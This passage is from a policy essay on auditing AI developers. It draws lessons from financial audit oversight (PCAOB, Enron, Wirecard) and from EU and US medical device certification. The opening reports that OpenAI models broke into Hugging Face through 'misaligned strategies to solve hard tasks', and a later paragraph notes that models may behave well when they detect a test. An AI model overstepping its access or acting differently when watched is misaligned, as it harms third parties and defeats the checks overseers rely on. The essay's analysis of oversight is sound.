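OpenAI may have made the change because it learned from the attack, as a responsible company should. Or its managers may have concluded that another incident would be ruinous while attorneys general were asking for documents and the European Commission was talking about recalls. Either explanation is acceptable to defenders of self-assessment backed by an authority, who expect official pressure to influence companies in this way. The weakness in their case is that the pressure arrived only after models had broken into another company.

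An outside auditor would probably not have changed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, since OpenAI made the cautious choice on its own. An audit could have been more useful in November, when OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. An auditor who ran the same tests on both models could have told the public whether OpenAI had corrected the faults or relaxed its standards. The power to block releases, which some bills in Congress would create, would matter most if a developer got the same bad results and wanted to release the model anyway.

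### Estimating what the companies missed

When a company discloses a failure, the public learns that someone found it and that the company was willing to admit it, but not how many other failures the company missed or kept quiet about. If two developers each disclose ten incidents in a year, the public can't tell from those disclosures whether one had eleven incidents and the other had a hundred. A developer with excellent monitoring may even look worse than a careless rival, because it finds more to report.

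The reasons companies give for their failures can also be incomplete. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page updated from July to September, explains that the company first treated the attack mainly as a security problem and later concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". The later diagnosis is more serious because securing the test environment better would not fix the problem. OpenAI deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but a regulator that had relied on the July version would have asked for the wrong remedy.

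A second, independent search can show roughly how many incidents a developer missed. For example, a developer might have a list of 80 incidents, and an auditor might search a random sample of its test records without seeing the list. If the auditor finds 20 incidents and only 10 are on the list, the developer has been catching about half of them, and the true total is probably around 160. If 19 of the 20 are on the list, the total is about 84 and the developer's checks are good.

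The estimate will be too low if the auditor and the developer overlook the same kinds of incident, which can happen if a model behaves well when it detects a test. The method also requires the developer's full list and its raw records. California cannot yet do this calculation for OpenAI because, according to the state's complaint, the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

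## What financial auditing shows

The law requires companies listed on a stock exchange to undergo both self-assessment and outside audit. Managers prepare the accounts and vouch for them, an independent auditor checks them, and in the United States a public body inspects the auditors' work. Research suggests that these inspections improve audits, although inspectors still find serious gaps in many of them. Germany relied on a private panel backed by a state authority. The panel, the authority and the auditor of the payments company Wirecard all failed for years to notice that €1.9 billion was missing from the company.

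### How an audit works

The yearly audit of a large American company runs roughly as follows:

1. Managers prepare the accounts under published accounting standards, and the chief executive and finance chief personally certify them. Managers also assess the company's internal controls, such as a rule that two people must approve each large payment.
2. The audit committee, a group of directors who do not work for the company's management, chooses the auditor and agrees the fee, which the company pays.
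3. The auditor works out where a serious error is most likely, tests the controls and checks a sample of transactions. It also seeks evidence from outsiders, for example by asking a bank to confirm a balance.
4. The auditor gives one opinion on the accounts and another on the controls. US law exempts smaller listed companies from the second.

NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of the agency's study of AI accountability, describes financial audits as "reviews of management's certified claims". The company assesses itself first, and its managers remain responsible for that assessment after the auditor approves it. Under this system, the maker of the tool for ranking job applicants would publish its bias figures and describe how it tests each version. A named executive would sign both statements, and an auditor would then check them.

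Auditors offer "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence that the accounts contain no error large enough to mislead investors. Suppose 5% of a company's invoices are false and the auditor checks 60 at random. The chance that all 60 are genuine is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the auditor will very probably pick at least one false invoice. If only one invoice in 1,000 is false, the chance of picking none is about 94%. Auditors accept this risk because a few false invoices seldom matter much to a large company's results. Checking more invoices would reduce the risk, but only if the auditor can recognise a forgery.

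### From peer review to public inspection

Before 2002, American accountants largely regulated themselves. Their professional body wrote the auditing standards, and from the late 1970s the large firms reviewed one another's work every three years. No large firm ever failed one of these reviews. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations also relied on experts from other companies for its inspections of nuclear plants, but it gave some plants bad grades.

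Enron, a Texan energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts in partnerships that it left out of its accounts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents as investigators approached. A rival firm that peer-reviewed Andersen still gave it a favourable report within weeks of the bankruptcy. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, and the firm soon stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

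Many scholars had expected auditors to protect their reputations better than this. In *AI Gatekeepers*, Langenbucher (2026) summarises the theory that an auditor with many clients has more to lose from a scandal than it can gain by helping one client cheat. She adds that this can fail if outsiders cannot tell a bad audit from a good one, if one client's fees outweigh the firm's reputation, or if individual auditors benefit from being accommodating. The prospect of ruin did not prevent misconduct at Andersen, which collapsed as a result, or at Boeing.

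Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act introduced the executives' certifications, made audit committees responsible for hiring auditors and barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that writes auditing standards, inspects accounting firms and punishes bad work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, approves the PCAOB's rules and budget.

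The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and at least once every three years otherwise. It must publish a report on each inspection, but it keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm corrects the problems within a year. This gives firms a reason to act quickly without making them afraid to talk to inspectors.

### What the inspectors find

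Inspectors record a Part I.A deficiency when an auditor issued its opinion without enough evidence to support it. If an auditor never checked how a company valued its inventory, for example, the audit is deficient even if the valuation was correct. A deficiency therefore does not prove that the accounts were wrong, but it means that investors were relying on an opinion the auditor had not properly supported.

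The table shows the share of inspected audits with at least one such deficiency. The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, whose clients make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market. The figures up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* and *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (both 2025). The 2025 figures come from Jha's *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026), which gives 38% instead of 39% for all firms in 2024.

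| Year of inspection | All inspected firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |
| 2025 | 23% | 8% |

These rates probably exaggerate how common deficient audits are. Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky and only some at random (Ho and Flook, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, 2026). But inspectors examine only parts of each audit, so they may miss deficiencies elsewhere in it. The Center for Audit Quality, the audit profession's own policy group, adds in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the reports are not meant as a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

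The rate also varies widely between groups of firms. In 2025 it was 32% for small American firms outside the global networks and 58% for foreign firms outside them. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits of brokerage firms they examined that year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The PCAOB has not yet set up a permanent inspection programme for those audits.

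Inspectors found too little evidence behind 46% of the company audits they examined in 2023. Many AI auditors will be small and new, and they will have far less guidance than accountants do, so legislators should expect many weak audits in the first years of a law like Illinois's. An inspector would have to recheck some of the work to find out how many.

### Whether inspection improves audits

Foreign companies that list their shares in the United States must use an auditor registered with the PCAOB, but for years China and several European countries did not let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients' accounts also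 contained fewer signs that managers had manipulated profits.

The study is useful evidence on deterrence because it compares auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not, so its results include any extra care that auditors took because an inspector might come. The Californian study of workplace inspections could not measure that effect. But auditors were not assigned to the two groups at random, and countries that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways that affect audits. An auditor may also issue more warnings because it is cautious, not because it found more problems.

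Investors seem to value the inspections. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett found in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020) that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' profit announcements after the inspection system began. The PCAOB introduced the system in stages, which helped the researchers separate its effect from that of other changes at the time. The study measured how much investors trusted the announcements, not whether the announcements deserved that trust, but these investors were risking their own or their clients' money and had reason to be careful about whom they believed.

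Congress eventually responded to the countries that refused access by passing a law in 2020 that would ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for several years in a row. In 2022, China let the inspectors in. A government that wants to inspect the auditors of foreign AI developers could make access a condition of selling in its market.

### Better auditors or gentler inspectors

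The Big Four's deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8% in one year. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts that better audits fully explain the drop. He calculates that a fall this large would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times, and that earlier progress pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. EY's rate fell the most, from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and then to 5%. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

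Kramer suspects that the PCAOB's board or the SEC removed findings that the inspectors had proposed. The four firms' reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, though all four shared a date the year before. A challenge by one or two firms could explain the delay. He admits that this is speculation, since the law keeps draft reports secret.

The PCAOB has come under political pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it, but the Senate dropped the proposal. The SEC then replaced four of the PCAOB's five board members and cut its budget, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* reports that the PCAOB completed 28 enforcement actions against auditors in 2025 before its chair left in July, and only five in the rest of the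 year.

The PCAOB's new leadership wants to rely more on the firms' own assessments. Its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, plans to use them to decide which audits to inspect, and says this could lead to more inspections (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program*, 2026). The board has also proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). But it has not stopped enforcing its rules altogether, and in November 2026 it created five new enforcement units, including one for "super intelligence" (Bramwell, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*, 2026).

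Other figures from 2025 are inconclusive. Small American firms also improved a great deal, and they have much less influence in Washington than the Big Four. The rate at the foreign members of the global networks rose from 24% to 26%, which is evidence against general leniency but not against leniency towards American firms. Logothetis says the PCAOB is still working out what caused the improvement.

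Brundage and colleagues want a body like the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors, and the PCAOB's recent history suggests how to design it. A levy on listed companies and brokers funds the PCAOB, so its inspectors do not depend on fees from the firms they inspect. But the SEC approves its budget and can remove its board members. An AI oversight body would need fixed terms for its members and a budget that the government of the day could not easily cut. It should also publish any finding that its board overrules, with the reasons, so that outsiders can judge whether a falling deficiency rate reflects better audits.

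### Wirecard and Germany's two tiers

Wirecard processed card payments for businesses. In September 2018 it joined the DAX, then an index of Germany's 30 leading listed companies, and it reported revenue of €2 billion for that year. It often had no licence to handle payments outside Europe, so it said it worked through partner companies there. Internal documents obtained by the *Financial Times* showed three of these partners supplying 95% of its operating profit in 2016. Wirecard said trustees were holding large sums from this business on its behalf.

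The *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), by the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, describes who was supposed to check German companies' accounts after the auditor. A private association, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), examined them first, and companies took part voluntarily. BaFin, Germany's public financial regulator, could request an examination and make a company publish its errors. It could normally take over a case only if the company refused to cooperate or rejected FREP's findings, or if BaFin had "substantial doubts" about FREP's work.

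FREP had some of the advantages that defenders of self-regulation claim. Its examiners had usually worked for ten years or more in accounting firms or companies, and it paid as well as the private sector did. Companies refused to cooperate in only 33 of 1,537 examinations over 15 years. When they disputed a finding, BaFin confirmed an error in about 80% of cases. ESMA judged that both bodies had enough skilled staff, so the shortage that hampered regulators in New York and at the FAA cannot explain what happened next:

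- **April 2015.** The *Financial Times* begins a series of articles questioning Wirecard's accounts.
- **December 2016.** FREP finishes examining the 2014 accounts, which it had chosen by routine rotation, and finds nothing wrong. A whistle-blower had contacted it in September.
- **February 2019.** After the newspaper reports forged contracts in Singapore, BaFin asks FREP to examine Wirecard's half-year accounts. It also investigates people betting against Wirecard's shares and bans such bets for two months.
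- **April 2019.** BaFin files a criminal complaint against several traders and two journalists. EY, Wirecard's auditor, approves the 2018 accounts.
- **October 2019.** The newspaper publishes internal documents about the partner business. Wirecard hires KPMG to investigate, and FREP decides to wait for KPMG's results.
- **April 2020.** KPMG reports that Wirecard could not produce the trustees' bank statements for about €1 billion.
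- **June 2020.** EY learns from the banks that Wirecard had submitted forged confirmations for €1.9 billion. Wirecard files for insolvency on 25 June.

FREP reached its own conclusion that the accounts were wrong on 6 July, eleven days after the insolvency filing.

### What each of them failed to do

EY should have obtained the balances directly from the banks. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that for more than three years EY had not asked a Singapore bank about an account said to hold up to €1 billion, and had relied instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest entities. EY said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud. EY finally exposed the forgery by contacting the banks, after KPMG's report had drawn attention to the accounts.

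FREP did not look closely at the parts of Wirecard's business that were in doubt. ESMA found that FREP treated the allegations with too little scepticism in its first examination. FREP then left the accounts unexamined for the next three years, although newspapers kept raising doubts. In March 2019 the *Financial Times* questioned whether much of the partner business existed. FREP took seven months to add that business to its second examination. Reporters had meanwhile looked for the partners' offices in Dubai and the Philippines and found them tiny or missing.

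BaFin relied on FREP without being able to check its work. BaFin could take over the case only if it had substantial doubts, but FREP's progress reports were too vague to give it grounds for any. In May 2020, after KPMG had failed to find the bank statements, BaFin twice concluded that it had no such doubts. One BaFin team received a complaint about Wirecard and did not pass it to the colleagues who dealt with accounts. Some members of its market abuse team traded in Wirecard securities. ESMA also criticised how often and in how much detail BaFin reported to the finance ministry, though it found no evidence that ministers had interfered.

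The law made all this worse, because neither FREP nor BaFin could order a forensic investigation of fraud. They could report a suspected crime to prosecutors, but believed they needed strong evidence first and may have lacked the powers to gather it. Confidentiality rules also stopped the regulator of auditors from telling BaFin or FREP when it found that an auditor had broken the rules.

Wirecard is strong evidence against self-regulation in which the public authority depends on what a private body chooses to pass on. As with Boeing, the state had severe powers but too little information to use them. The case does not show that a compulsory outside audit is enough, since Wirecard had one every year. A whistle-blower and journalists raised the alarm long before any official checker did, and BaFin responded by pursuing two of the journalists. KPMG did better than the other checkers by focusing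 on one specific question and demanding original bank statements.

ESMA's reviewers warned that they had the benefit of hindsight and had examined only one company, so their findings may not describe the German system as a whole. The AI Act avoids that system's worst flaw, because a market surveillance authority can demand a provider's documents and data without first having to doubt anyone else's work. But an authority that waits for a provider to report its own faults could be as badly informed as BaFin was.

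### What Germany changed

A 2021 German law abolished the private tier, and since January 2022 BaFin has examined company accounts itself. It can demand information from auditors and other third parties, search premises with a court's permission, and announce an examination while it is under way. The law also banned BaFin's staff from trading in the companies it supervises, required listed companies to change auditors after ten years, and made careless auditors liable for larger sums.

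ESMA reviewed the changes in July 2024. Its announcement, carried by IEU Monitoring (2024), says that Germany had substantially strengthened the system and made BaFin more independent. According to Börsen-Zeitung's *Grounds for a gentle rebuke*, the two remaining complaints were that BaFin should be more clearly independent of the government and that its staff should face stricter rules on disclosing their share dealings. The reforms brought better powers and fewer conflicts of interest, but there is no good measure yet of whether they catch more false accounts.

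German legislators replaced the private panel with direct state examination and kept compulsory audits. They evidently thought neither state examination nor audits would be enough alone.

### What AI regulators can copy

PwC told NTIA that policymakers should treat financial reporting as the "gold standard". PwC is one of the Big Four accounting firms and would gain from a market in AI audits. NTIA judged the financial reporting system "relatively effective", which is easier to defend, but that system works under conditions that AI only partly meets.

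| Condition | Company accounts | Hiring tools | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled standards | Yes, with some room for judgement | Few so far | Few so far |
| A fixed period to examine | A finished financial year | No, a tool may change every week | No, models and safeguards may change within days |
| Something definite to verify | Bank balances, debts and stock | Selection rates, if employers share their data | Computing use, but not the chance of a catastrophe |
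| Readers who bear the loss | Investors and lenders | No, employers read the audit and applicants bear the harm | Only partly, since the public bears much of the risk |

The last row matters because investors who lose money can sell their shares or sue. They have a reason to read the auditor's opinion and punish bad work. Rejected applicants can seldom do this, so a public authority has to apply more of the pressure.

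The order of work is the easiest feature of financial auditing to copy. The AI provider assesses itself, a named executive signs the assessment, and an auditor then checks the signed claims. NTIA reports a proposal for public companies to assess their controls over AI risk every year and have auditors attest to the result. This can be done without an agreed measure of how safe a model is, because an auditor can establish whether the company tested every release and whether anyone could stop one. However, good controls do not prove that the product is sound. Legislators could exempt small software companies from the audit, as they exempt small listed companies from the auditor's opinion on financial controls.

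AI auditors should also adopt financial auditors' practice of asking outsiders for evidence, which EY neglected. They could question the same employers and cloud providers whose data would help a public authority. The answers would be harder for a company to falsify than its own files, but they would cover only what outsiders know independently.

An audit committee for AI would let the auditor report to someone other than the managers who want to release the product. Langenbucher proposes one, partly because lawyers, engineers and auditors will need help understanding one another. The committee required by the White House Accord could do this job if its members were independent and had some expertise. Langenbucher also wants auditors to publish their methods and issue a short certificate or score for each system. Employers could then compare tools without reading technical reports.

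She advises against copying strict liability, a proposal from finance that would make auditors pay for some failures even if they had done their work carefully. Accountants can judge a client against established rules, but the rules for AI are still changing. The auditor's opinion is equally hard to transfer to AI. An auditor can give "reasonable assurance" about a bank balance by checking with the bank, but has no equivalent source to confirm that a model will not help cause an epidemic.

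## What medical device certification shows

Much of the AI Act's design comes from EU rules for products such as medical devices. European manufacturers assess the simplest devices themselves and hire private notified bodies to certify the rest. In the United States, a public agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews most of the riskier devices. In Europe's best-known failure, a notified body kept certifying a company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The EU then tightened its rules, which caused long delays, and is now preparing to loosen some of them. For software, the FDA tested approving trusted companies instead of each product, but found that it lacked the legal powers and that a good company's products often still needed checking.

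### Private certifiers and a public agency

Both systems sort devices by risk, and outsiders examine the riskiest most closely.

| Risk | Examples, with EU class | Before sale in the EU | Before sale in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Bandages, wheelchairs (I) | The manufacturer declares that the device complies | Most devices need no review |
| Medium | Hearing aids (IIa), ventilators (IIb) | A notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and checks the files of a sample of devices | The FDA usually checks that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale |
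| Highest | Pacemakers, breast implants (III) | A notified body audits the quality system and examines the file of each device | The FDA reviews evidence that the device is safe and effective |

Since 2021, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment has been in class IIa or above. A company that sells a program for reading X-rays therefore needs certification from a notified body, whereas the maker of a tool for ranking job applicants will assess its own product under the AI Act.

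A European manufacturer can choose any notified body in the EU that is qualified for its type of device. It pays the body's fees, and the certificate lets it sell the device throughout the EU. Manufacturers also pay fees to the FDA, but they cannot choose a more lenient regulator for the US market.

The two systems have also required different evidence. For example, under the European rules in force until 2021, the manufacturer of a device that burns away heart tissue to treat an irregular heartbeat could focus on showing that the device was safe and burned tissue as designed. The FDA would also want evidence that patients' heartbeats improved. If European devices turn out worse, the lower standard of proof may be as much to blame as the private certifiers.

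State review also has weaknesses. *From Registry to Reality*, a 2025 commentary on the monitoring of high-risk devices, notes that the route for "substantially equivalent" devices does not require proof that the new device is itself safe and effective. The US Institute of Medicine recommended abandoning that route. Even on the strictest route, only a minority of manufacturers have to run randomised, blinded trials, and many studies measure a substitute for the patient's health, such as a test result.

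### Industrial silicone and eight announced visits

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants that surgeons fitted in several hundred thousand women worldwide. It hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland had to examine the design of the implants and audit PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for making and inspecting them. The design specified approved medical silicone, but PIP filled many of the implants with cheaper industrial silicone.

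TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). TÜV Rheinland never inspected the company's business records or had the implants examined. PIP's founder later told police that employees hid the evidence before the auditors came. The French authorities discovered the industrial silicone in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptured implants.

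PIP could pass its audits because the auditors compared its documents with each other. Delivery notes and invoices from its suppliers might have shown what it was buying. EY made a similar mistake at Wirecard, where it relied on the company's papers instead of asking the bank. In both cases the auditor could have checked a plain fact with an outside source.

The FDA had also inspected PIP in 2000, because the company sold saline implants in the United States. It found serious manufacturing faults and sent PIP a warning letter. These were different implants, so the inspection doesn't prove that the FDA would have found the industrial silicone. But an inspector that PIP had not chosen did find problems at the factory early on.

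### Who pays when a certifier misses fraud

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. A German appeal court rejected her claim. It held that certification was not meant to protect patients, and that announced visits were enough as long as nobody suspected improper production.

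Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what the law required of a notified body. The court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. If they had evidence that a device might not comply, however, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. The court also held that certification exists to protect patients, but left it to each country's law to decide when patients can claim compensation.

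The judges called this a "duty to be alert". The duty has a weakness, because a certifier that never looks at invoices is unlikely to find evidence that obliges it to act. Allowing auditors to wait until they are suspicious therefore gives them a reason not to look for problems.

German and French courts then judged the same conduct by TÜV Rheinland differently. Langenbucher reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice cleared the company, holding that it could rely on PIP's documents and did not have to check independently what was in the implants. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a commercial court in Toulon had already held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it. An appeal court reversed that decision, but France's highest court revived the claims in 2018, and later rulings found TÜV Rheinland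 negligent.

Victims therefore waited more than a decade for an answer that depended on where they sued. Such remote and uncertain liability gives certifiers little reason to inspect more carefully. The AI Act requires its own notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but Langenbucher points out that it does not make clear whether the insurance must cover harm to the public or only claims by the provider.

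### A fake hip

In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and *The Daily Telegraph* tested whether notified bodies would object to a danger that was plain from the manufacturer's own file. TÜV Rheinland, by contrast, could say that a determined fraudster had deceived it. The reporters invented a company and a metal hip implant, basing the design on a real implant that its manufacturer had withdrawn because it shed metal debris into patients' bodies. They offered the file to several notified bodies, and at least one was prepared to approve the design.

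The reporters approached only some of the notified bodies, and their fake hip never reached the market, so the test does not show how many bad devices have reached it. But a manufacturer needs only one certificate. If 10 of 80 notified bodies are lenient, a company with a bad device can look for one of those 10. The quality of the worst certifiers then matters more than the average. The same would be true of AI auditors if developers could choose freely among them.

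### Stricter rules and too few certifiers

In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies add unannounced audits to their regular checks. The text, in the legal database Lexaris, acknowledges that notified bodies interpreted the law differently and behaved differently. A regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021, then made the main reforms binding:

- **Unannounced visits.** A notified body must visit each manufacturer it certifies without warning at least once every five years, and test samples of its devices. At PIP, that would have meant at least two surprise visits between 1998 and 2008.
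- **Joint assessments.** Experts from the Commission and other member states help the national authority to assess a notified body. A country can no longer approve a lenient certifier by itself.
- **Stricter designation.** Every existing notified body had to apply again, and to show that it had enough staff with clinical and technical knowledge.
- **A second opinion.** For some of the riskiest implants, an independent panel of experts can comment on the notified body's assessment before it issues a certificate.

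These reforms address the failures at PIP and in the hip test quite directly, but they also reduced the supply of certifiers just as demand increased. Europe had roughly 80 notified bodies for devices in the early 2010s. By late 2022, only 36 had qualified under the new regulation, although manufacturers had to renew their old certificates and many software companies needed a certificate for the first time. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, about one for every four applications. A certificate typically took 13 to 18 months.

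The EU feared that hospitals would run out of essential devices, so in 2023 it let manufacturers keep selling many older devices under their old certificates until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. The number of notified bodies has since risen to about 50, but the earlier shortage also reduced safety, because devices that had passed only the older, weaker checks stayed on sale for longer.

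An AI law that required outside assessment of every high-risk system could face the same shortage of assessors. It would probably have to exempt existing products, as the EU did with devices, or accept assessors who were not ready. Legislators could reduce the shortage by introducing the requirement in stages, starting with the systems that could do the most harm.

### The EU prepares to loosen the rules

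The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would reduce the burden of the 2017 rules. Certificates now last at most five years. Under the proposal, they would generally have no expiry date, though notified bodies would still carry out periodic reviews and audits, according to a UK government memorandum. Routine audits would be less frequent and more often remote. Notified bodies would make unannounced visits only "for-cause", according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025).

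The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) argues that this would free notified bodies and regulators from "repetitive, low-value administrative tasks" and let them focus on devices that raise concerns. The experiment with pollution inspectors in Gujarat gives this some support, since targeted inspections cut pollution more than random ones did. Indefinite certificates also seem reasonable if somebody keeps checking the evidence about each device.

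Restricting unannounced visits is harder to defend. The German appeal court excused TÜV Rheinland because nobody had suspected PIP. If unannounced visits were allowed only "for cause", a manufacturer that hid its fraud well would face none until patients were hurt.

The reform is close to completion, but Parliament and the member states' health ministers must still agree on a common text before it becomes law. The European Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). The ministers agreed on their position on 8 December 2026 (Chronicle.lu, *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO*, 2026).

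TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the ministers' version would mean fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. It would prefer to give manufacturers with a proven record lighter and cheaper audits. Its members sell those audits and would lose business under the reform, but their proposal would at least make a company earn lighter treatment.

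The European Commission proposed that most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements should no longer apply directly to medical devices. The European Union had already taken a smaller step in July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus allowed the Commission to limit particular AI Act duties for products whose own safety law gives equal protection. Such changes avoid making manufacturers prove the same thing twice. Whether they lower safety depends on how well the device rules deal with problems they were not written to address, such as unrepresentative training data.

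### Safety alerts for devices approved first in Europe

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, studied 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that Europe approved between 2005 and 2010. They searched for safety alerts and recalls up to early 2016, and compared devices that reached patients first in Europe with those that reached them first in the United States.

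Of the 232 devices approved first in Europe, 62 (27%) had an alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 (14%) approved first in the United States. After adjusting for differences between the devices, Hwang and colleagues estimated that the rate was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in Europe, though the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere between 1.4 and 6.2.

The difference is substantial, but the way Europe checked devices may not explain all of it. Manufacturers chose where to apply first, and those with a risky or experimental device had reason to start in Europe, where they needed less evidence. Of the 232 devices, 103 did not gain American approval during the study, and these may have been the weakest. A device that started in the United States may also have reached Europe in an improved version. Finally, an alert records that someone found a problem, not how many patients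 it hurt.

The study also can't separate the effect of using private certifiers from the effect of the lower standard of proof they applied. If the FDA had used Europe's standard, it might have approved many of the same devices. The study covers the period before the 2017 regulation, so it is evidence about the system that failed in the PIP case rather than the present one.

Earlier approval has benefits too. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) examined 27 heart devices newly approved in Europe and found that only seven had American approval, which came three to seven years later. A patient with no other treatment could gain a great deal from getting a device that much sooner. But one of the researchers behind the 2016 comparison told TCTMD, in *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety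 Alerts*, that European doctors seem to wait for the results of American trials before they recommend a device. If so, European patients gain less from early approval than the dates suggest, and Europe relies partly on evidence that the FDA demanded.

Researchers have struggled to find out more because notified bodies keep their evidence private. Wild and colleagues had to use data from Austrian assessments from around the same time instead. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a 2012 review, describes a request to manufacturers for information about 192 devices that had been the subject of British safety alerts. Four manufacturers supplied the information, which included the name of the body that had approved the device. The 2025 *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes a reply that describes a notified body as "a client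 working on behalf of the manufacturer".

The FDA publishes summaries of its reviews, so outsiders can criticise its decisions. If AI auditors had to publish the name of every system they approved, researchers could later check which auditors' clients had the most problems.

### Recalls of AI devices

The FDA's record with AI is also imperfect. In August 2025, researchers from Johns Hopkins and other universities reported in *JAMA Health Forum* on 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of the devices, or about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices with no reported clinical validation tended to have more recalls.

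The FDA had cleared most of these devices as "substantially equivalent" to older ones, a route that often requires no tests on patients. The early recalls suggest that such tests would have revealed some faults before sale. A public agency that requires little evidence can miss faults, just as a private certifier can.

Problems that appear after a medical device is sold can be hard to interpret. According to Reuters in February 2026, the FDA had received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and injuries involving a navigation system for sinus surgery since its manufacturer added AI, compared with fewer than ten before. The reports were unconfirmed, and increased use could explain some of the rise. Even when surgical staff witness an injury, it can be difficult to tell whether the software, the surgeon or chance was responsible.

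### Approving the company instead of the product

Because software changes so often, the FDA began the Software Precertification pilot, or Pre-Cert, in 2017 to see whether it could judge the company first and then spend less time on each product. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* describes the planned procedure:

1. The FDA appraises the company's culture of quality and how well it develops, tests and maintains software.
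2. For each new product, it decides whether a review before sale is necessary at all.
3. If so, it carries out a shorter review.
4. After release, data on how the product performs in use show whether it is still safe and effective.

Nine companies took part: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. There were nine because US law requires an agency to get special approval before asking ten or more people or organisations the same questions. All nine volunteered, and several were large companies with a reputation to protect, so the group was unlikely to include the kind of company that most needs watching.

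The FDA tested the idea in two ways, according to its report *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022). In the first, staff took applications the agency had already decided and replaced some of the usual software documents with a summary of the company's appraisal. In the second, they assembled a mock application from the appraisal and a shortened review, and compared it with the normal review of the same product. The normal review always decided whether the company could sell the product, so the tests put no patients at risk.

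Encouragingly, appraisers learned more from data on how a company's processes worked than from its written procedures. They gathered 250 measures that companies used, on topics such as complaints, defects, security and how often a company had to withdraw an update. An AI auditor could ask for much of the same information.

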